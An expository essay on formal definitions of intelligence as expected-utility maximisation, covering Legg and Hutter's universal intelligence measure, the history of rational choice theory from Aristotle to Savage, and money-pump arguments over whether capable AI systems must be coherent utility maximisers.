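# Formal definitions of intelligence as utility maximisation, and whether they can be calculated

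## Agents, rewards and what a formal definition has to do

A formal definition of intelligence is a mathematical rule that assigns a degree of intelligence to anything that can act. The most developed definitions of this kind in artificial intelligence (AI) research treat a system as intelligent to the extent that its choices lead, on average, to the outcomes that count as success. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed the best-known version, which combines a system's performance across every task that a computer could generate. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed another in the 1990s, called bounded optimality, where the standard is the best program that a given finite machine can run. Both draw on the economic theory of rational choice, and both raise the question of whether anyone can calculate what they define.

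People readily call a friend who does well in calculus intelligent, or a cat that hides when someone mentions the vet, but they disagree about machines. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that systems like ChatGPT were intelligent, and when respondents picked intelligent entities from a list, these systems ranked between ants and amoebas. In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego called the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI "clear" in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Johnson reported for the university that they believe artificial general intelligence has already arrived.

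A year separates these positions, so better models may explain some of the difference. They cannot explain all of it, because the survey's respondents disagreed about the same systems at the same time. About 56% of the students called them intelligent, compared with roughly 23% of senior researchers. Yet more than 80% of respondents chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as marks of intelligence. Perhaps they still disagreed about the systems because those terms are vague.

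This vagueness dates from the beginning of the field. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", rested on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal did not include such a description.

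Animals and organisations raise similar difficulties. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a visual test may underrate them. If the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. A firm pursues goals and adapts to its market, but it can't take an IQ test. IQ is also unsuitable because it gives a person's standing relative to a group, and no stable group exists for machines whose performance keeps changing. For these reasons, Legg and Hutter looked for an absolute scale.

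### Agents and environments

Legg and Hutter looked for common ground among ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence. In most of them, an individual deals with an external situation that cannot be fully known in advance, and succeeds to a greater or lesser degree. Legg and Hutter condensed this into a working definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

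In this setting, an *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each step, the environment produces an *observation*, which the agent sees, and a *reward*, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an *action*, and the cycle repeats. The record of observations, rewards and actions so far is the *history*. Formally, an agent is a rule that takes any history and returns a probability for each available action, while an environment returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. These definitions don't depend on how the agent works inside, so it could be a computer program, a firm or a person.

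The reward takes the place of a goal. A designer could build a goal into each agent, but it would then be limited to that goal. Explaining the goal in words requires an agent that understands language, which rules out dogs and many machines. Animal trainers use treats instead. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get a treat, but the trainer can make almost any behaviour earn one. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that with rewards, an observer may not know whether an agent that scores badly failed to solve the task or failed to work out what the task was.

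Economists and philosophers usually begin from a more general notion. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much someone prefers them. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Reward is a special case of this scheme, in which the outcome is a whole history and its utility is the sum of its rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-collecting agent, to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because people who build AI systems may want to specify the goal themselves.

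### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with a simple game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0.

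Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of these show exactly one head. Guessing one head therefore earns 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0, or 50 cents a round on average, while guessing zero or two heads earns 25 cents. A player who knows the coins are fair has nothing to learn and should guess one head every time.

Now suppose that each coin lands heads 80% of the time.

| Guess | Average reward, fair coins | Average reward, biased coins |
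|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | $0.25 | $0.04 |
| 1 head | $0.50 | $0.32 |
| 2 heads | $0.25 | $0.64 |

The player who keeps guessing one head now earns half of the available reward. More generally, if each coin lands heads with probability p, two heads come up with probability p² and exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p). Guessing two is therefore best when p is above 2/3, and by the same reasoning guessing none is best when p is below 1/3.

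No single guess is best for every pair of coins, so a player who does not know the bias has to learn it. This requires a *prior*, a set of weights on the possible environments before any observation. Suppose the player gives equal weight to fair coins and to the 80% coins. Guessing one head then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.41, and guessing two has 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.445, so the player guesses two. The coins show no heads. Fair coins do this 25% of the time and the biased coins only 4% of the time, so the weight on fair coins rises to 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. The expected reward is now about 0.48 for guessing one head and 0.30 for guessing two, so the player switches to one, still following the rule of choosing the guess with the highest expected reward.

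The player in this game sees the coins whatever the guess, and so gives up no reward to learn. In other settings, an agent may have to sacrifice reward to find things out. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly secures 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to later rewards, so a formal definition has to specify that weight.

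Another of Legg and Hutter's examples gives a reason to judge agents by expected reward rather than by the reward they happen to receive. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers "Yes", not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does so on this round. A player not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might answer "No" and live. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck" and maintain that "Yes" was the intelligent answer.

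The verdict is plausible, but it relies on averaging over environments as well as coin tosses. In the environment this player faces, "Yes" is fatal every time. It is the intelligent answer only on average across the many environments that would look the same after twelve rounds, and only if those with a hidden gunman carry little weight. The prior therefore affects who counts as intelligent, as well as what the agent chooses.

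### Definitions and tests

A definition fixes what intelligence is, whereas a test is a procedure for detecting it. The psychologist Edwin Boring deliberately merged the two in 1923 when he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test" (quoted in Brock 2026, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*). He called this a narrow definition and meant it as a starting point for discussing the tests. Anyone with a test can apply it. But a programmer could assemble separate routines for completing number sequences, matching shapes and solving verbal analogies, and the resulting machine might earn a respectable IQ score while being next to useless at anything else. Under Boring's definition the machine would be intelligent, and there would be no grounds for saying the test was wrong.

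Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence. In his imitation game of 1950, judges converse by text with a human and a machine, and the machine counts as intelligent if they cannot tell which is which. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that this test reveals almost nothing about what intelligence is. The results also vary with the judges, one of whom mistook a human for a machine on the grounds that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

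Legg and Hutter defend separating the definition of intelligence from the tests for it by comparing intelligence with randomness. Roughly speaking, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If mathematicians *defined* randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests.

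This is a good argument against defining a thing by its tests, but a weaker one for trusting any particular definition. Mathematicians have arrived at the same class of random sequences by several independent routes, and nothing comparable has happened with intelligence. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 62% of respondents did not believe that an adequate test of intelligence exists, and without one it is hard to discover that a definition is wrong.

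Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a way of choosing between definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that a proposal to replace a vague concept with an exact one is more or less satisfactory, not strictly right or wrong. He judged such proposals by their similarity to the old concept, their exactness, their fruitfulness for science and their simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would have nothing to do with what people mean by the word. A definition can still depart somewhat from ordinary usage. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, their narrower concept of fish proved more useful than the old one.

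### Four demands on a definition

Calls for a "rigorous" definition of intelligence tend to run together four properties that a definition can have separately:

- It is *formal* if it consists of mathematics with no undefined terms, so that everyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer.
- It is *computable*, or calculable, if some finite procedure works out that answer.
- It is *tractable* if the procedure is also fast enough to use.
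- It is *measurable in practice* if an observer can estimate the answer for a real person, animal or machine from the evidence at hand.

Kolmogorov complexity is formally defined but not computable. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. Most irregular strings of the same length have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can produce them. Once the computer is fixed, every string has exactly one value. Yet no procedure finds that value for every string, because a search through the shorter programs runs into some that never halt, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure uses Kolmogorov complexity to weight environments, so it is not computable either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein,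 Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still calls the measure "hypothetical" and uses it to give some grounding to informal descriptions of advanced AI, not to score actual systems.

Perfect play in chess has a formal definition and is computable, but it is not tractable. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a program could in principle work backwards from every possible ending, but no existing computer could finish the calculation.

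Measurement is a further difficulty, as the Two Coins Game shows. An observer who knows a player's rule can calculate the expected reward in one line of arithmetic, but an observer who can only watch has to estimate it. A player who always guesses one head with fair coins will average $50 per 100 rounds, but a total of $42 or $58 would not be unusual. By contrast, people can run Turing's game on real machines, but it has no formal definition.

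Confusion between these properties has led to disputes. Smith proposed a test in which an agent solves a stream of computer-generated problems, and he kept it feasible by restricting it to problems in P, broadly those that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Legg and Hutter object that a practical restriction has no place in the definition of intelligence, since agents that could solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent. They seem right, but their objection concerns the tasks an agent faces. It does not show that researchers should accept a definition whose value nobody can calculate.

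### The claim under examination

The formal definitions assume that being intelligent means being good at achieving goals, and that expected utility gives "good at" an exact meaning. Someone can accept one assumption and resist the other. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, counts Legg and Hutter's working definition among the many that relate intelligence to performance in decision making, but rejects their reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

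The idea that intelligence consists in achieving goals is less widely shared than its prominence in AI might suggest. In a survey by Højer and colleagues, 55% of respondents considered goal achievement relevant to intelligence, compared with 86% for generalisation. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition in terms of goals already includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience, because these all help an agent reach its goals across many environments. It also includes any useful capacities that humans happen to lack. On this view, intelligence is the effect of such capacities rather than a list of them. This argument will not satisfy someone who thinks that *how* a system reaches its goals matters too.

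On exactness, Brock objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. Expected utility is a quantity, but calculating it requires someone to have already assigned numbers to the outcomes. In the Two Coins Game, those numbers are the dollar amounts. When a doctor chooses between treatments or a government chooses between policies, someone first has to decide how much better one outcome is than another.

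## How rationality came to mean maximising expected utility

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, traces back to Aristotle the idea that an action is intelligent, or rational, if the agent can expect it to achieve the agent's objectives. He follows the refinement of this idea through the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld and the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. The older texts only partly support this history. As the theory of choice became more precise, it lost several conditions that Aristotle had thought essential.

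### Aristotle on means and ends

Russell relies on a passage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* where Aristotle writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." Doctors take healing as a settled end, and orators take persuasion as theirs, and they look for a way to reach it. If several ways would work, they ask which is easiest and best. Then they ask how to bring about that means, working backwards until they reach something they can do now. If a step is impossible, for example because it needs money they can't get, they give up the search.

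Aristotle thinks we do not deliberate about ends, because if we deliberated about everything we would never stop. In his view, ends come from wishes, which can be mistaken. A good person wishes for what is truly good, while a bad person may wish for anything.

Russell's account leaves out a distinction that Aristotle draws in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* between cleverness and practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good ends, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. This makes it different from a skill. A doctor who gives the wrong dose on purpose may be a better doctor than one who does so by mistake, but deliberate error in how to live is worse than accidental error.

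Aristotle sets further conditions on good deliberation. A clever bad man who reasons correctly to the result he wanted, but ends up with "a great evil", has not deliberated well. Neither has someone who reaches the right action through false reasoning, and someone who takes a long time falls short of someone who gets there quickly. Aristotle does allow that a person can deliberate well relative to a particular end, and Russell's definition uses this limited sense.

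David Hume dropped the requirement that a rational person's ends be good. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason discovers facts and causal connections, while the passions supply our ends. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Suppose a doctor and a poisoner know the same pharmacology, and each succeeds nine times in ten. Aristotle could call both of them clever, but only the doctor could be practically wise. If each person's own goals supply the utilities, the two score the same. This narrower standard has the advantage that people who disagree about the good life can still agree on it, and they can apply it to a chess program. It also fits the word "intelligent" fairly well, because most people would call a master criminal intelligent. It fits "rational" less well, because it gives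 no grounds for criticising someone who plans superbly for a ruinous end. Russell uses the two words interchangeably, which makes the development from Aristotle to expected utility look more direct than it was.

### Weighing outcomes by probability

Aristotle knew that people deliberate about matters whose outcome is uncertain, but in these passages he offers no way to compare a likely small benefit with an unlikely large one. The *Port Royal Logic*, a French textbook published in 1662, does offer one. Russell credits the book to Arnauld alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists his fellow theologian Pierre Nicole as an author.

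Arnauld and Nicole, in *Logic* (1662), complain that people look only at the size of what they hope for or fear. They mention a princess who, after hearing that people had died under a collapsed roof, would not enter any house until someone had inspected it. Other people panic at thunder, although Arnauld and Nicole reckon that lightning kills at most one person in two million. They advise considering the good or evil together with its probability.

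They illustrate this with a game in which ten people each stake one crown and a single winner takes everything. Each player stands to gain nine crowns or lose one, which sounds attractive, but losing is nine times as likely as winning. In modern notation the expected gain is

0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0

so the game is fair. If an organiser keeps one of the ten crowns, as Arnauld and Nicole say lottery organisers usually do, the winner gains only eight and the expected result becomes a loss of a tenth of a crown per player.

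Russell reasonably describes this as a proposal to maximise expected value, though Arnauld and Nicole give no general formula for choosing among several actions. Unlike Hume later, they were not neutral about ends. Their book concludes that because salvation is infinitely valuable, the smallest improvement in a person's chance of it is worth more than all worldly goods together, and that spending one's life on anything else is the greatest madness. But every action that offers some chance of an infinite good has infinite expected value, so the method cannot rank a large chance above a tiny one.

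### The St Petersburg game

The same difficulty can arise with ordinary money. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, described a game with a die to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French writer on games of chance. Montmort replied that such problems had "no difficulty" but did not work out the answer. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728.

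In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible length of game contributes exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so a player who maximises expected money should pay any price to play, even though three games in four pay $4 or less.

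Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated 1954) solved the problem by separating the value of money from its amount. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who finds a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but the poor man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price. The odds and the prize are the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money would do for each of them, which Bernoulli called its utility.

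He then assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. If wealth x grows by a small amount dx, utility grows by b·dx/x for some constant b. Adding up these increases gives a logarithm, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

The calculation is simplest if we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the player's existing wealth. A prize of 2ⁿ dollars then has a utility of n.

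| First head on toss | Probability | Prize | Contribution to expected money | Utility of prize | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | $1 | 5 | 0.156 |
| All | 1 | | infinite | | 2 |

The last column adds up to 2 because each prize is double the one before, while its utility is only one higher. A guaranteed payment of $4 also has a utility of 2, so the game is worth $4 to this player. Bernoulli's own prizes were half as large, and he took the player's existing wealth into account. He valued the game at two ducats for someone who owned nothing, about four for someone with 100 ducats and about six for someone with 1,000.

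Bernoulli's rule also explains why insurance can benefit both sides. He describes a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. By this rule, the merchant should buy the insurance if he has less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and an insurer should sell it only if he has at least 14,243 rubles.

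But the choice of a logarithm was an assumption about how people value money. Cramer had reached a similar solution ten years earlier with other assumptions. For the game with Bernoulli's prizes, he got 13 ducats by assuming that any sum above about 17 million is worth no more than 17 million, and 2.9 ducats by assuming that the utility of a sum is its square root. Expected utility does not determine which of these prices is right, because each follows from a different utility function.

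Using a logarithm does not fully solve the problem, because larger prizes bring it back, as the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. If the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the last, their utilities in base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is again infinite. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a rational agent's utilities must have an upper limit. Legg and Hutter's framework has such a limit on the reward at each step, which lies between 0 and 1.

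### From measuring satisfaction to checking consistency

Russell writes that this line of thinking persisted to the present day. In economics, however, it had a long interruption. Zappia (2026) recounts in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* that the economists William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall agreed with Bernoulli that additional money brings less and less utility, but rejected his rule for risky choices. They saw no way to separate a gambler's enjoyment or dislike of gambling itself from the utility of the prizes. In 1921 Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes added another objection, arguing that many uncertain events lack the numerical probabilities that the formula requires.

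Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, answered both objections in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He proposed to work out how strongly people believe or desire something from the bets they would accept, instead of asking them. Zappia describes three steps in Ramsey's method, which a simple case can illustrate.

1. Find an event that a woman does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. She would rather have a week's holiday than a week's work. If she is indifferent between "holiday if heads, work if tails" and the reverse, she must consider heads and tails equally likely.
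2. Set the utility of the holiday at 1 and the work at 0. If she is indifferent between a long weekend for certain and a coin toss for holiday or work, the long weekend has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between five days off and a coin toss for the holiday or the long weekend, the five days have a utility of 0.75.
3. Offer her the holiday if a certain horse wins its race and work if it loses. If she finds this exactly as good as five days off for certain, then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.75, and her probability that the horse will win is 0.75.

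The method assumes that she maximises expected utility, as Ramsey acknowledged, so the resulting numbers alone cannot show that she does. But if no single set of numbers fits all her further choices, she is not maximising expected utility.

Ramsey also gave a reason why a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability: if they don't, she can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a horse wins, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20 and will pay out only $1, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. According to the abstract in the Cambridge University repository, Ramsey replaced his psychological reading of probability with one based on consistency in *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929).

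Ramsey did not think consistency was enough. In the 1926 essay he wanted beliefs to be "consistent not merely with one another but also with the facts", and suggested judging habits of thought by how often they lead to true opinions. He died in 1930 before he could develop this, and economists ignored the essay for twenty years.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore arrived at a similar method without citing him. They took the probabilities as known, as in a lottery, and proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. They thus derived utilities from choices, the reverse of what Bernoulli had done. Morgenstern later recalled that von Neumann was surprised economists had never noticed such an obvious way to measure utility.

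The statistician Leonard Savage completed the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that if a person's preferences among uncertain prospects are consistent in certain ways, both their probabilities and their utilities can be derived from those preferences. Savage worked out much of this before reading Ramsey, and then acknowledged that Ramsey had anticipated him.

The meaning of "utility" had changed by then. Bernoulli used it for the benefit a person gets from money. The economist Jacob Marschak's *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950) defines it, given certain postulates of rational choice, as the quantity whose mathematical expectation "is maximized by the rational man". This makes it true by definition that rational people maximise expected utility. The substantive claims are all in the postulates, which exclude some people from counting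 as rational. Marschak showed that they permit gambling but rule out a "love of danger", the kind of feeling that had troubled Jevons and Marshall. The post-war theory dealt with their objection partly by classing such feelings as irrational.

Zappia, citing the historian Nicola Giocoli, describes the result as a new conception of rationality. Economists had wanted to explain why and how people decide, but now being rational meant only being consistent. Hume had already dropped Aristotle's requirement that ends be good. Requiring only that people choose "as if" they were maximising expected utility removed Aristotle's conditions on manner and time too. Someone who chooses consistently out of habit satisfies Savage's theory as well as someone who reasons carefully, however long the choice takes.

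Consistency alone is also a poor definition of intelligence. A man who is certain that every coin will land tails, and bets accordingly, may lose his savings while satisfying all of Savage's conditions, because he maximises expected utility by his own probabilities. Legg and Hutter's measure and Russell's bounded optimality both avoid this problem by scoring an agent on its performance in environments chosen by whoever applies the definition. Both use the arithmetic of expected utility from economics, but restore something like Ramsey's demand that beliefs should fit the facts.

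### How AI adopted the rational agent

Russell (2017) recalls in *Defining Intelligence* that early AI researchers gave a program a logical goal, such as reaching a place or constructing a building, and considered it intelligent if it produced a plan guaranteed to achieve that goal. This resembles Aristotle's method of working backwards from an end. This approach is also a special case of maximising expected utility, in which success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0 and the program knows exactly what each action will do.

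The special case fails when nothing is certain. Suppose a delivery robot can cross an icy yard in one minute, with a 2% chance of falling, or go round it in ten minutes, with a 0.1% chance. Neither plan is guaranteed to succeed, so a program that accepts only guaranteed plans must reject both. Choosing between them requires the probabilities and a judgement of how bad a fall is compared with a nine-minute delay.

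When Russell arrived at Stanford University in 1982, researchers there were building expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. They considered probability largely irrelevant and argued that it could not work. One practical obstacle was that a complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient has more than a billion entries, one for each combination.

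The computer scientist Judea Pearl overcame this with Bayesian networks, diagrams that link each fact only to the few others that directly influence it. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, 30 facts require at most 240 numbers. Russell remembers that two graduate students in medical AI, Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman, brought the idea to Stanford after reading Pearl's work. Pearl's 1988 book convinced Russell that what he had heard about probability was wrong, and that probability worked much better than the rules his colleagues favoured. This is one participant's memory of one university, but it helps explain the timing, because researchers could take expected utility seriously as a basis for AI only once they had a workable way to handle the probabilities.

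Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, organised the field around the rational agent. Russell later called this approach the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner receives a number for each road, such as its travel time, and looks for the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, receives a rule for assigning them and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Russell now argues against giving machines fixed objectives, but he still considers the model an accurate description of how the field has worked.

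Other disciplines use nearly the same mathematics. Control theorists minimise a cost, statisticians minimise an expected loss, operations researchers maximise a reward, and economists maximise utility or welfare. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so methods from one field are easy to use in another. The study of sequential decisions under uncertainty began in economics and operations research, where the algorithms typically handled problems with up to a million states. Reinforcement learning researchers extended it to backgammon, which has about 10¹⁹ positions, and Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

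Russell takes this agreement as a sign that the definition is right. The agreement shows that the mathematics is useful, but a thermostat could maximise its objective perfectly and few people would call it intelligent. Success at a goal seems to indicate intelligence only when the task is hard or the range of tasks is wide, and expected utility by itself measures neither difficulty nor range. Legg and Hutter's measure addresses this by adding up performance over many environments. Russell doubts that any single scale can describe AI systems adequately, because a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse.

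Russell had a more basic worry about perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, however hard it is to work out. The economist Herbert Simon had long argued that real decision makers cannot meet this standard. "We can't even maximize utility on a chessboard," Russell says, though a chessboard is a tiny, fully visible part of the world with known rules. He concluded that AI would never get anywhere if it was the attempt to build perfectly rational agents.

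## Whether goals always fit a single utility number

Legg and Hutter express every goal as a sum of rewards, and the rational agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook maximises expected utility. Both approaches assume that a single number can measure how good an outcome is for an agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives exact conditions under which this is true.

### The four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. In the usual notation, A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B that it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B that it is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the axioms in this form:

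| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it finds them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences do not run in circles. |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both options does not change which is better. |
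| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and such that the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

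A medical example shows how the proof works. Suppose a patient regards full recovery as the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and death as the worst, with a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between the two is exactly as good to her as living with a limp. If that gamble has a 90% chance of recovery, the limp has a utility of 0.9, much as in Ramsey's method. Now suppose treatment X leads to recovery or a limp with equal probability, while treatment Y has a 96% chance of recovery and a 4% chance of death. By independence, replacing the limp with the 90% gamble leaves X just as attractive to her. X then has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 chance of recovery and a 0.05 chance of death. Y has a 0.96 chance of recovery, so she chooses Y. These chances of recovery, 0.95 and 0.96, are the treatments' expected utilities, and the same replacement works for any other lottery.

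The theorem doesn't describe how the patient makes her decisions. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000, and he may never have had a price in mind.

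The theorem also does not show that an agent's goals are sensible. A patient who preferred a limp to recovery, and death to both, could satisfy all four axioms. The theorem gives no reason to expect that people or machines satisfy the axioms, so conclusions about real agents need a further argument.

### The argument from exploitation

The best-known argument of this kind holds that agents who violate the axioms lose out. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

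1. If an agent violates any of the axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that end in a guaranteed loss.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses, because developers will put great effort into making them competent.
3. Highly capable AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and so behave as if they maximise expected utility.

Such a series of trades is called a *money pump*. In Arbital's example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She starts with a slice of mushroom pizza.

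| Offer | Why she accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap mushroom for pineapple, for one cent | She prefers pineapple to mushroom | Pineapple, one cent poorer |
| Swap pineapple for onion, free | She prefers onion to pineapple | Onion, one cent poorer |
| Swap onion for mushroom, free | She prefers mushroom to onion | Mushroom, one cent poorer |

She now has the slice she started with and one cent less, and the trader can begin again. No utilities fit her preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion.

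Inconsistent exchange rates have a similar effect. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges.

### Agents that see the trades coming

The pizza eater could work out where the trades were leading and refuse the first one. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that some money pumps work even on agents who reason backwards from the last trade.

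Suppose she holds a slice of onion pizza and knows that a trader will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. First, she can pay one cent to end the trading and keep her onion slice. If she refuses, she can swap the slice for pineapple. If she refuses that too, she can swap it for mushroom.

She begins with the last offer, where she would take the mushroom. If she refused the pineapple, she would therefore end up with mushroom, which she likes less, so she would accept the pineapple. If she refused to pay, she would then end up with pineapple, and she would rather have onion and be one cent poorer, so she pays. She could have kept the onion slice for free by refusing all three offers.

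She could still escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it, but at the last offer she would have to keep the onion slice while preferring the mushroom. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the pumps against this and the other standard objections. However, he aims to show that violating the axioms is irrational. A prediction about AI systems also depends on what developers can build, and they might well build a system that keeps to its plans.

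### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that the theorems often cited for the exploitation argument do not support it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention losses. Ramsey's bookmaker argument does, but it constrains only beliefs. The closest candidate is the complete class theorem, which states that if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But this theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

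Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference in two ways, even though it always has to choose something, and that completeness allows only the first. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one as soon as it contains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap.

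A trader can try to exploit the gap. The woman owns the egg and swaps it for the album, since she does not prefer the egg. She then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she does not prefer the album to that either, and ends up a dollar worse off. But her preferences never forced her to make these swaps, and she can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can reason backwards. The pizza eater cannot avoid the problem so easily.

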